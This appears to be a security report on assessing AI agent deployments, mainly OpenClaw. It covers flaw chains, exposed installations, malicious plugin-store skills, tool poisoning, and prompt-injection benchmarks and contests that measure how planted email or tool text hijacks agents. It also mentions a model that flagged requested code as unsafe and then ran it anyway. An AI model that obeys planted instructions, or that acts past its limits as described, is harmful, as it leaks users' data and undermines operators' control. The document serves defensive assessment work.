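- When a bug report contradicted the code, the assistant often believed the report.
- The model read the raw text of a report, which could contain instructions that the developer couldn't see on the web page.
- The assistant could run only commands from an approved list, but some of those commands could start other programs.
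- The container in which it ran could connect to outside servers and reach storage that held copies of subscribers' code.

The second product let users build and publish their own chatbots with tools. Users could run their own code by design, so the testers examined what that code could access. It could connect freely to the internet, and the container it ran in held certificates and details of internal services. Data from earlier runs also remained in storage, where a later user might find it.

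Both products ran code with too many privileges and too little isolation, and both left sensitive material where that code could reach it. These are old mistakes with well-known remedies. Prompt injection was the way into the GitHub assistant, but the second product had a debugging feature that ran users' code without involving the model, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have protected it.

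When asked what they had relied on, the GitHub assistant's developers argued that users who tag a report "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". That is hard to defend when the report can contain text the user can't see. The developers had also trusted the monitoring on their existing cloud servers, but it raised no alarm because the malicious actions came from a trusted internal service. A test should therefore record whether the defenders noticed the attack.

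A penetration test that finds nothing shows only that one team failed to get in with the time and access it had. These two tests found basic errors in both products that formal review hadn't prevented.

### Inherited access and exposed installations

Some of the risk in an installation comes from how people set it up. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued guidance on this in May in a case study, *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), which draws on the experience of government agencies and companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It cites the OpenCVE database, which listed more than 400 CVEs for OpenClaw by late April, with over 100 rated high and over 10 critical. A critical flaw here is one that could let a remote attacker take full control without signing in.

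The total includes flaws that the developers have since fixed, so a buyer can't infer from it how many remain in the current version. It also depends on how many people were looking for flaws.

IMDA notes that OpenClaw by default has the privileges of the user account that installed it, so it can open any file that user can open, including the credentials OpenClaw stores for itself. An attacker who takes over the agent gets the same access without exploiting another flaw. If an administrator installed the email assistant under their own account, a planted email could expose far more than one employee's files. IMDA recommends a separate device or cloud machine, a low-privilege account and credentials created for the agent alone.

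It also recommends negative tests, in which the tester attempts something the rules forbid. For example, a rule meant to block network access may have no effect because of how the container's network is configured. The tester would discover this by attempting a forbidden connection, but not by reviewing the written rules.

Another worry was that many people had put OpenClaw on the open internet. In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 21,639 reachable installations on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys searched for web pages with the title of OpenClaw's control page under the software's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot.

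A match means that the page answered a request from the internet. Most of these installations still required a token, a secret code, before anyone could see or control the agent. An attacker would need to steal a token, find an installation that didn't require one or exploit an unpatched flaw. Censys didn't test whether any of these was possible, so its count doesn't measure how many machines were exploitable.

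Unreachable installations weren't necessarily safe either. Techzine reported on CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that let an attacker steal the token if the user clicked a malicious link, even when the agent accepted only local connections. The developers had fixed it on January 29, but most of the installations scanners had found were running older versions. The version number therefore matters to an assessor at least as much as whether the control page is reachable.

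Later counts vary widely. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports more than 30,000 installations observed between January 27 and February 8. In May, the search engine Shodan showed about 65,000 public OpenClaw servers, while its competitor ZoomEye showed about 180,000. This nearly threefold difference in the same month suggests that the counts depend heavily on the method used. Scanners can also miss installations that their owners reach through an encrypted tunnel.

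### Claw Chain and the limits of severity scores

Security teams often decide what to fix first by a flaw's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score rates one flaw at a time. In May 2026 the data-security company Cyera disclosed four flaws in OpenClaw that an attacker could use together. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) gives these scores and effects:

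| Flaw | Score | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | 9.6, critical | Sandbox to host: writing files outside the sandbox |
| CVE-2026-44115 | 8.8, high | Command check to secrets: an apparently safe command could return credentials |
| CVE-2026-44118 | 7.8, high | Ordinary process to owner: a local program could gain the owner's powers |
| CVE-2026-44113 | 7.7, high | Sandbox to host: reading files outside the sandbox |

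The attacker first needs code running inside the sandbox, which a malicious plugin or prompt injection could provide. The two data-leak flaws then expose files and credentials, the ownership flaw gives control of the agent's settings, and the write flaw allows lasting changes to the host. Cyera reported the four flaws to the developers in April, and the developers fixed them all before the disclosure.

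One of the four flaws was critical by itself, so the scores partly reflected the danger, but they could still have led a team to the wrong decision. If a company had blocked only the critical flaw and left the others for later, an attacker in the sandbox could still have read credentials and gained the owner's control over the gateway's configuration and scheduled jobs. That control would probably have offered another way to stay in the system. OpenClaw aims to fix critical flaws within 7 days and high-severity ones within 30, which would be a long gap if the high-severity flaws together could do most of the damage.

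Suwansathit and colleagues found a clearer case, in which no flaw was critical. Three advisories, each rated moderate or high, concerned where the gateway could connect, which credential it sent and who could change the command rules. Together, the flaws they described opened a path from a model's tool call to full control of the host. Each part of the software relied on another part to do the checking.

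Settings can combine in the same way. MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes an attack that used several OpenClaw server settings to take control of the host after one click on a link. To look for such combinations, an assessor can start a test inside the sandbox, as if an earlier defense had already failed, and see how far they get.

### The dispute over what counts as a vulnerability

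OpenClaw's developers judge security reports against their published trust model, in which plugins are trusted code and users who share a gateway trust one another. Anyone who can change the gateway's files on the host counts as a trusted operator. Approval prompts for commands are meant to help the operator avoid mistakes, not to protect hostile users from one another. Under this model, a report that a plugin ran a command, or that one user of a shared gateway could read another's conversation, describes expected behavior.

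OpenClaw's developers list their priorities in order: decide who can talk to the agent, limit where it can act, and assume that someone can manipulate the model. They therefore want reports of cases where a manipulated model gets past a limit.

The developers do apply this rule against their own product. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in the limit on an agent's changes to its saved settings. Only the owner could use the affected feature, which might normally justify a lower severity rating, but the developers kept the rating at high because the model "is not a trusted principal" in their design.

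The rule also affects advisory counts. In March, GitLab's database listed *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), an advisory that clarifies the trust model. A count of advisories may include that clarification as a flaw and leave out the injection reports that the developers closed.

Critics object that the trust model excuses missing protections. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes an attack in which planted content leads the agent to add an attacker-controlled chat connection without a click from the user. Zenity blames the lack of firm separation between untrusted content and the user's intent. A vulnerability report can fall outside the trust model solely because the product has no limit for an attacker to bypass. By May, OpenClaw's developers had blocked agents from changing most of the gateway's settings, so an attack that changed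 one of those settings would now count as a bypass.

*Securing Agentic AI* (Brauchler, 2026) calls OpenClaw's open permissions "vulnerable by design". Brauchler, a technical director at the security firm NCC Group, argues that a sandbox restricts where code runs but doesn't protect the data the agent is handling, which is often what the attacker wants. To find urgent emails, Brauchler proposes instead that a separate agent with no tools read each message and return only true or false. Ordinary code then checks that the answer is one of those two values, so at worst an email gets the wrong label. This works well for sorting mail, but it wouldn't let the email assistant answer the supplier, because a useful reply depends on what the supplier wrote.

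The assumption about plugins is also hard to maintain. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that OpenClaw treats a loaded skill as if it expressed the operator's wishes, even when a stranger wrote it, and researchers have found many malicious skills in OpenClaw's public store. CertiK adds that the developers designed the security model for a trusted local machine and that real deployments soon outgrew it.

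The trust model is a reasonable way to decide which vulnerability reports need a patch, but a poor way to decide whether a company should deploy the product. If a planted email got the assistant to send out a customer's file using its normal search and send tools, a vendor with OpenClaw's rules could close the report as no vulnerability, even though the file had leaked. An assessment should report that outcome alongside any true bypasses and label which is which.

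### How the model behaves when persuaded

An auditor can establish from the code and settings that the email assistant is able to send a file to any address, but not whether a particular email would cause the model to do it. In Eykholt and colleagues' second test, the model identified the code the testers had asked for as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway, which nobody could have predicted from the platform's source code.

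The software that enforces the rules has the same difficulty. A manipulated model requests a tool in the same form as a model doing its job, so the request passes a check that looks only at the request if the rules allow that tool. OpenClaw's developers warn that smaller and older models are generally easier to manipulate, so an owner who switches to one to save money may weaken an installation that has just passed an audit, even though the code hasn't changed. Measuring that effect takes attack experiments.

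## Surveys of plugin stores and tool interfaces: plugin and API security

A plugin adds third-party code and text to an agent. According to Snyk (2026), a company that sells security software, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public plugin store, without a security review in early February 2026. Researchers have since scanned ClawHub and similar stores several times. Their estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from less than 0.2% to about 12%, largely because they used different samples and standards of proof.

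### Three ways a plugin can do harm

A plugin's code can be malicious or badly written. Koi, another security company, found two ClawHub skills that searched a prediction market as advertised but also opened a backdoor during an ordinary search. Badly written code can also do damage, for example by having the agent show the user a web link that contains the account's secret key.

A plugin's description can also mislead the model, which researchers call tool poisoning. A poisoned description might contain an instruction unrelated to the tool, or praise meant to make the model pick the tool over a legitimate one. The model reads the descriptions before it chooses a tool, so a poisoned tool can influence the agent without running.

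Skills consist mostly of instructions, which gives an attacker much more text to work with. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 157 malicious skills. They found 84% of the harmful elements in the main instruction file and only 8.5% in program code, so scanning only the code would have missed most of them.

Finally, a plugin can change after someone has approved it. The publisher might release a harmful update, or the plugin might fetch some of its content from the publisher's server each time it runs, and that content can change while the files the reviewer saw stay the same. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a financial-advice skill on ClawHub that loaded its list of products this way, so the publisher could change what agents recommended after users installed the skill. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub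 skills fetch outside content that can control the agent, compared with 21% of the skills it confirmed as malicious.

### API security for an agent

Suppose the email assistant looks up delivery dates through an outside shipping service. Each side needs to authenticate the other. The service should check which agent is calling and for which customer, and the harness should check that it has reached the real service. The harness can do this by verifying the server's certificate and comparing its address with an approved list. The tool's name isn't sufficient proof, because an attacker can publish a tool whose name differs from the real one by a short suffix.

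The assistant's token should allow only reading this company's deliveries, and it should expire soon. The harness can add the token after the model writes the request, so the token never enters the model's context and the model can't leak it. Many skills instead instruct the model to write the key into its own commands.

The model also writes the arguments of each call, so ordinary code should check them before the call goes out. For example, a delivery lookup needs an order number. If the tool also has a parameter for the user's contacts, the harness should drop that argument or refuse the call.

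Code should check a service's response before the model reads it. If the service is supposed to return a date, the code can confirm that it did and discard everything else, including any planted instructions. Like Brauchler's true-or-false answers, this check doesn't help when the task depends on free text, such as a supplier's email.

An assessor can test these controls by trying to break each rule, for instance by presenting another customer's token or returning an extra field from a test server. The tests should cover the whole connection. *MCPSecBench* (2025) sorts 17 types of attack by whether they target the server, the protocol, the client that makes the connection, or the host application that contains the agent. Attacks on each of the four succeeded against at least one of three products (Claude Desktop, Cursor and an OpenAI product). The protocol and host weaknesses, which a review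 of the servers alone would have missed, affected all three.

### What the store surveys counted

In early February 2026, Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and labeled 341 of them (11.9%) malicious. Yomtov checked every finding. Koi published the names of the skills but gave no written criteria for "malicious" and no estimate of how many it had missed. All but six appeared to come from one campaign, which disguised password-stealing malware as software that the skills needed, so the count mostly reflects how prolific one attacker was. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 7.7%.

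Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reports that 283 of 3,984 skills, or 7.1%, expose credentials. These are working skills rather than malware, but their instructions make the agent pass keys, passwords or, in one case, credit card numbers through the model and into its logs in readable form. Snyk's own scanner, which combines fixed rules with several language models, flagged the skills. Snyk staff confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, but the company doesn't describe a similar check of the 283. The scanner also flagged the same problem in 5 of the top 100 skills on skills.sh, another store. Either popular skills have this flaw almost as often as the rest, or some of the flags are false alarms.

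The sample is also slightly unclear, because Snyk describes the 3,984 skills as the whole of ClawHub in one report and as coming from ClawHub and skills.sh in another. Snyk also warned readers that a skill they had installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. That would be true only if people picked skills at random. Snyk's detectors found no critical flaws in the top 100 skills, so the typical user's risk was probably lower.

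Koi and Snyk both sell products that find such skills, and both used their reports to promote free scanners. This commercial interest is a reason to look for academic confirmation of their counts, though the counts may be correct.

Liu and colleagues provide some. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community indexes, neither of which vets what it lists, and narrowed them down in three steps:

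1. Pattern matching, with a language model's help on the instructions, flagged 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded what it did. Suspicious behavior appeared in 762.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

Those 157 skills are 0.16% of the sample, and the stores removed all of them after Liu and colleagues reported them. The study's standard of proof is much stricter than a scanner's flag, but its count is a lower bound because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each run lasted at most 60 seconds. When they rechecked a tenth of the candidates that had failed the second step, 1.9% were missed attacks, which suggests about 80 among all the failed candidates. Another 93% contained triggers that hadn't fired in time. If a tenth of such skills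 across all the failed candidates were malicious, the true total would be more than three times as high.

Two later studies were also large. *MalSkills* (2026) introduces a detector and applies it to about 150,000 skills from seven stores. The detector flagged 620, and two of the researchers confirmed 400 of those by hand. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Rivera and colleagues published ClawHub's own verdicts on 67,453 of its skills, using the latest version of each as of May 31. They work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners involved.

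| Survey | Skills examined | Malicious | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | Audit; one researcher checked every finding |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) | Scanner, then human review |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) | Scanner, test run, two reviewers |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 (0.27%) | Scanner, then two reviewers |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) | Verdict by a language model |

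Koi's 11.9% and Koc and colleagues' 0.3% describe the same store, ClawHub, four months apart. In between, ClawHub removed many malicious skills and grew more than twentyfold. Koc and colleagues warn against treating their figure as a measure of how common malicious skills are, since no person checked most of the labels. The absolute numbers vary less than the percentages, which depend heavily on how many harmless skills people published in the meantime. None of these percentages is the chance that a particular company has installed a malicious skill, so an assessor has to list and examine that company's skills to find out.

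### What ClawHub changed, and how well scanning works

In February OpenClaw began checking every skill on ClawHub with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines. A language model also summarizes what each skill's code and instructions do. ClawHub approves a skill automatically if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious and blocks downloads if it is malicious. It rescans active skills daily. OpenClaw cautioned that a skill that misdirects an agent in plain language won't match any virus signature.

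In June OpenClaw added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions, excessive access and mismatches between a skill's stated and actual behavior. Each skill now has a card listing its publisher, its abilities and its scan results. An AI reviewer called ClawScan weighs the scanners' output and issues the final verdict.

These changes address Koi's finding more directly than Snyk's. VirusTotal is designed to catch password-stealing malware, but a carelessly written skill that logs a key isn't malware. SkillSpector's findings are advisory and don't block a skill by themselves.

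Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that the store hadn't blocked. Two used nearly the same delivery method as the campaign Koi had exposed, and another used an evasion technique that a different company had disclosed in March. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. Removing a skill without banning its publisher achieves less, because the publisher can upload it again. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a renamed copy that was still available, with nearly 100 installations, after ClawHub had taken down the original. Other stores also miss malicious skills. Of the 400 in *MalSkills*, 262 came from three stores that already claimed to check for them.

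This is partly because each scanner finds different things. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a scanner that searches for dangerous code patterns. For any two of them, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both. Of all the flagged skills, 82% were flagged by only one scanner. Among the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Fifty were flagged by no scanner, and ClawScan reached those verdicts from other information, such as where the skill came from.

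Blocking every skill that any scanner flags would remove 53% of the store, which isn't practical. SkillSpector flagged a third of the skills that ClawScan had marked as clean. One of them got the highest possible risk score for copying the user's meeting notes to local files, which is its advertised function. A buyer can use a flag like this to see how much access a skill needs, but someone still has to decide whether the task justifies that access.

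To measure how many attacks a scanner misses, researchers need skills they know to be malicious. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They generated most of the malicious skills and kept only those whose harmful behavior occurred when an agent used them in a sandbox. The best detector designed for skills caught 98.4% of those with malicious code but did far worse on those with malicious instructions. Some tools from related fields were nearly useless because they flagged almost everything, including, in the worst case, 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

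Guo and colleagues also collected 703 malicious skills from real stores, but 81% came from two accounts, so a test on these alone would have been misleading. VirusTotal's detection rate differed by 66 percentage points between the two sets, enough to move it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. A vendor that reports a high detection rate on real malware may have shown only that its product recognizes one campaign. The generated skills have a different weakness, since future attackers may not write anything like them.

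### Experiments on attacks through MCP

SkillSpector flagged possible tool poisoning in 5,084 ClawHub skills, but ClawScan classified 1,621 of those as clean. Counting suspicious descriptions in a survey doesn't establish whether they would fool an agent. Testing that requires an experiment in which researchers give an agent the descriptions and observe what it does.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, ran such an experiment with ten models. They started from 304 working, commonly used tools and altered their names, descriptions, parameters or responses to make 405 malicious tools. The agents had 65 ordinary tasks, such as finding papers on a topic, while the attacker had one of six goals, such as changing a sensitive file. Combining these gave about 2,000 test cases covering 12 types of attack. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's workspace showed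 that the attacker had reached the goal.

On average, the attacks succeeded in 40.35% of test cases, with each attack type weighted equally. Poisoned descriptions containing an instruction worked in 20% of cases, and tool responses that impersonated the user worked in 46%. In the simplest and most effective attack, the tool requested information it didn't need, and the model supplied it in 76.5% of cases. Checking the tool call's arguments could stop this attack without recognizing hostile text.

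More capable models mostly did worse. The table ranks them by how many of the user's tasks they completed while under attack.

| Model | User tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 32.5% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.5% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.0% | 58.6% |
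| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.9% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.4% | 60.9% |

The attacker's goals also required tool calls, so a model that handled tools badly often failed at the attacker's tasks as well as the user's. Its low attack rate is therefore weak evidence of security. GPT-5 is the main exception to the trend, but its average combines two very different results. It obeyed responses that impersonated the user in only 0.3% of cases but gave away the unnecessary information in 98.75%. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current products. An assessor could rerun the test on the model a product uses.

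Zhang and colleagues also tested a defense called MCIP, in which a smaller model screens tool calls for signs of risk. To weigh safety against usefulness, they multiplied the two measures:

Net score = share of user tasks completed × (1 − attack success rate)

On average, MCIP cut attack success from 40.4% to 28.7% but also cut completed tasks from 56.5% to 48.9%, so the net score rose only from 33.7% to 34.9%. GPT-5's net score fell from 53.0% to 46.7%. The researchers note that blocking an unnecessary argument may make a tool call fail because an expected value is missing. They suggest cleaning such values before passing them on. The attacks weren't adaptive, so MCIP might do worse against a real attacker.

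Multiplying a survey's percentage by an experiment's success rate would not give a sound estimate of the danger, because SkillSpector flags some harmless skills, while every malicious tool in the experiment was built to attack. Neither study measured how many people installed such a tool. The experiment is better evidence that a product needs a particular check, and the surveys help to decide which checks to add first.

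### Signed and pinned versions

A digital signature lets the harness verify who published a plugin and that nobody has altered it since. Pinning means installing one reviewed version and refusing any other until someone approves it. Both are standard in ordinary software, and ClawHub already computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each skill, which pinning requires. Signing was still only a proposal there when Koc and colleagues wrote in June.

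These measures protect against changes after approval, but they don't help if the plugin was malicious when the reviewer approved it, or if it fetches its instructions from a server as it runs. A tool on a remote MCP server is even harder to protect, because its owner can replace the code without sending the user anything. The harness can at least save the tool descriptions and request a new review when one changes. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to be responsible for reviewing updates promptly.

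Knowing who published a plugin may be more useful than it seems. One publisher was behind more than half of Liu and colleagues' confirmed cases, so blocking by publisher would have stopped many known attacks at once. But a blocked publisher can easily open a new account, and a signature from an unknown publisher is weak evidence that a plugin is safe.

### ToolGuardian: rules about what a tool does

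*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) proposes a more thorough check before installation. Deochake works at the security company SentinelOne. The system collects facts about a tool from four sources: its description, a trace of its requests to the operating system, a trial run with fake outside services, and its source code. It might find that the tool can run shell commands, or that it contacted a server its description doesn't mention. The system then applies written rules to reject the tool or admit it with restrictions, with a warning or freely. For example, a rule can reject any tool that combines shell commands with network access. The same facts always lead to the same decision, and an auditor can see which rule caused it.

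They tested it on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. The malicious tools were real open-source tools that had been altered but kept their original descriptions.

| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 |
| + system traces | 5 | 0 |
| + trial run | 6 | 0 |
| + source code | 7 | 2 |

The system did no better than chance when it had only tool descriptions. Traces and trial runs helped because they recorded what the tool did. Source code exposed one more malicious tool, but it also revealed powerful functions in two legitimate ones, including a terminal controller that needs them. More evidence doesn't necessarily improve decisions if the rules treat every powerful tool as dangerous.

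With only 16 tools, one different decision changes either rejection rate by 12.5 percentage points. The absence of false rejections in the middle rows is also less impressive than it looks, because the system restricted all eight harmless tools there and admitted none without restrictions at any level of evidence. A company might accept such restrictions for the email assistant, but users of a general-purpose agent would probably look for ways around them.

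ToolGuardian can also check each call while the agent works. In one scenario, a database tool reads records and another tool then posts an update to GitHub. Each call is harmless alone, but together they can send private records to an outside service, so the rules block the sequence. The system decided all 20 test scenarios correctly, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps. But Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together, so the result mainly confirms that the rules work as intended. A store that reviews one plugin at a time can't catch harmful combinations, because the harm depends on which other plugins the user has installed.

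## Attack experiments and public contests: resistance to prompt injection

Researchers measure how often planted text gets an agent to act by giving the agent ordinary tasks and planting the text themselves. Published attack success rates range from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how hard the attackers tried, how many attempts they had and what counted as a success, so an assessor should read a study's method before interpreting its success rate.

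### How an injection test is built

A test case needs a user task, a place where an attacker could plant text, and an action the attacker wants the agent to take. For the email assistant, the user task might be to tell the supplier the delivery date. The planted text goes in the body of the supplier's email, and the attacker wants the assistant to send a price list to an outside address. After the run, the tester checks whether the supplier got the right date and, separately, whether the price list went out.

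AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, is the best-known test of this kind. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel, Slack and banking), each with its own simulated tools. A scenario pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious one.

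Attack success and performance on users' tasks have to be scored separately because an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. In *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of 19 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell for only 8.4% of attacks, but its score on users' tasks dropped from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt a company's work would therefore have been fairly successful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell for even fewer attacks, 3.2%, but only because its runs hit a spending cap and stopped early.

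The measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. In INFUSE, a language model that read the records of the runs counted 19.6% of attacks as successful on average, while a set of fixed rules counted 15.4%.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that AgentDojo comes only with fixed attacks, which existing defenses quickly beat. It also covers agents that call tools but not agents that write code or operate a screen. CAISI fixed bugs in it and added more serious attack goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address, sending out all of a user's cloud files, and sending a personalized phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. INFUSE tests newer models. In public contests, people invent new attacks instead of relying on a fixed list.

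### CAISI's experiments with new attacks

In experiments published in January 2025, CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest of these standard attacks succeeded in 11% of scenarios.

CAISI's staff then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the office workspace and measured them on tasks they had set aside. Using separate tasks matters because an attack tuned to one task might not work on any other. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target company.

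Nothing about the agent had changed between the two measurements. A buyer who saw only the 11% would have badly misjudged it.

CAISI also examined five of the attacker's goals separately. The average success rate was 57%, but this combined goals as different as sending a harmless email and stealing files for ransom. Running a malicious script succeeded often and was very damaging. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that it still deserves attention because a single success would do so much harm. For the email assistant, it would make sense to report the rate for leaking a customer's file separately.

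### What repeated attempts add

Most tests try each attack once. Language models pick their words partly at random, so an attack that fails today may work tomorrow, and sending another email costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent resists 99% of attempts (p = 1%), an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts (k = 100) has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

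CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times. The news site VentureBeat reports a similar measurement from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests. In that test the agent operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards.

| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost exactly 100% |
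| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost exactly 100% |

In both cases, repeated attempts helped the attacker a lot, but much less than the formula predicts. With a 17.8% chance of success per attempt, eight independent attempts should have been enough to reach 79%.

The formula fails because the average hides large differences between scenarios. Suppose that out of 100 scenarios, an attack always works in 50, never works in 20, and works 23% of the time in the other 30. The average success rate for one attempt is then 57%. After 25 attempts, the attack has worked at least once in nearly all of those 30 scenarios but in none of the 20, so the total is 80%. These proportions are invented, but they reproduce both of CAISI's figures. The attempts are not independent, because a failed attempt is evidence that the scenario is one of the hard ones, which makes the next attempt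 less likely than average to work.

The formula therefore gives an upper limit for an attacker who keeps sending the same prompt. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a small test on one small open model, in which the estimated chance of success within ten attempts was over 99% with fresh attempts and 93.6% when the attacker resent one prompt. A skilled person who studies the failures could exceed the formula's limit, because p rises as they go.

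An attacker who emails the AI assistants of a thousand companies once each can still expect ten leaks on average if the success rate is 1%, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Defenses at the level of the model, and how they fared

Developers have three main ways to make a model itself harder to hijack. They can mark which parts of the input are trusted, train the model on examples of attacks, or put a separate classifier in front of it to block suspicious text. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations (Nasr et al.) tested all three, along with a few more sophisticated schemes, by attacking 12 published defenses with methods adapted to each. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported attack success rates close to zero.

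In each of their automated attacks, a program proposes a text, scores how close it came to the goal, keeps the best candidates and tries again. In the version based on reinforcement learning, the attacking model got 32 sessions of five tries for each test case. The researchers tested agents on 80 cases from AgentDojo. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges.

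The table covers the ten defenses against prompt injection. The other two were designed to stop users from extracting harmful content, and at least 96% of attacks on them succeeded.

| Defense | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers set trusted text apart | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
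| StruQ | Training on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a second model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

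Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the marking defenses had let through as little as 1% and MetaSecAlign 2%. The researchers compared the automated search with the human participants on a subset of challenges. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

These rates count cases in which a long search eventually found a working attack, so they are a poor guide to how often a single malicious email would succeed. The automated attacks on classifiers also received the classifier's confidence score after every try, which a stranger sending emails wouldn't see. StruQ's test only required the model to print a fixed phrase, which is easier than getting an agent to move money. Nasr and colleagues caution that the benchmarks differ too much to rank the defenses. But the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96% on tasks from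 the same benchmark, which is hard to explain except by the quality of the attack.

The researchers deliberately assumed a well-resourced attacker to find out whether a defense works at all, not how many resources it takes to break. A company might reasonably care about the resources required. The researchers accept that classifiers are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks, and most attackers are probably unsophisticated.

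#### The cost in false alarms

Many of the attacks that got past the classifiers looked like ordinary office messages about company procedure. Nasr and colleagues found that the classifiers already raised more false alarms than the other defenses and couldn't catch these attacks without flagging many more harmless messages.

When attacks are rare, even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose the email assistant reads 10,000 messages, one of which is hostile, and its classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The company's staff would have to look through about 100 false alarms to find the one attack, if the classifier caught it. They would probably stop checking carefully well before they had gone through them all.

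Marking text is less disruptive, since nothing gets blocked, but it may also be less effective. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a warning in the prompt reduced the estimated attack success rate over ten attempts from 99.8% to 99.5%. The warning would probably have more effect on a larger model.

Training a model to resist prompt injection can also make it ignore legitimate instructions. People often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in a file, such as the steps in a setup guide. A model that has learned to ignore every instruction outside the user's message couldn't do that job, though it would be safe from some attacks. A test should therefore include harmless files with legitimate instructions and count how often the agent wrongly refuses to follow them.

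### The Gray Swan contest

Nasr and colleagues tested add-on defenses. The largest body of public evidence on how well the models themselves resist indirect injection comes from a contest that Gray Swan, a security company, held in late 2025 in partnership with CAISI, CAISI's UK counterpart and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models whose names were hidden from them.

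Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a screen. In one, an assistant checks a user's inbox for urgent mail, and the attacker wants the assistant to mark an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attacker controls one piece of text and can see the whole conversation up to that point.

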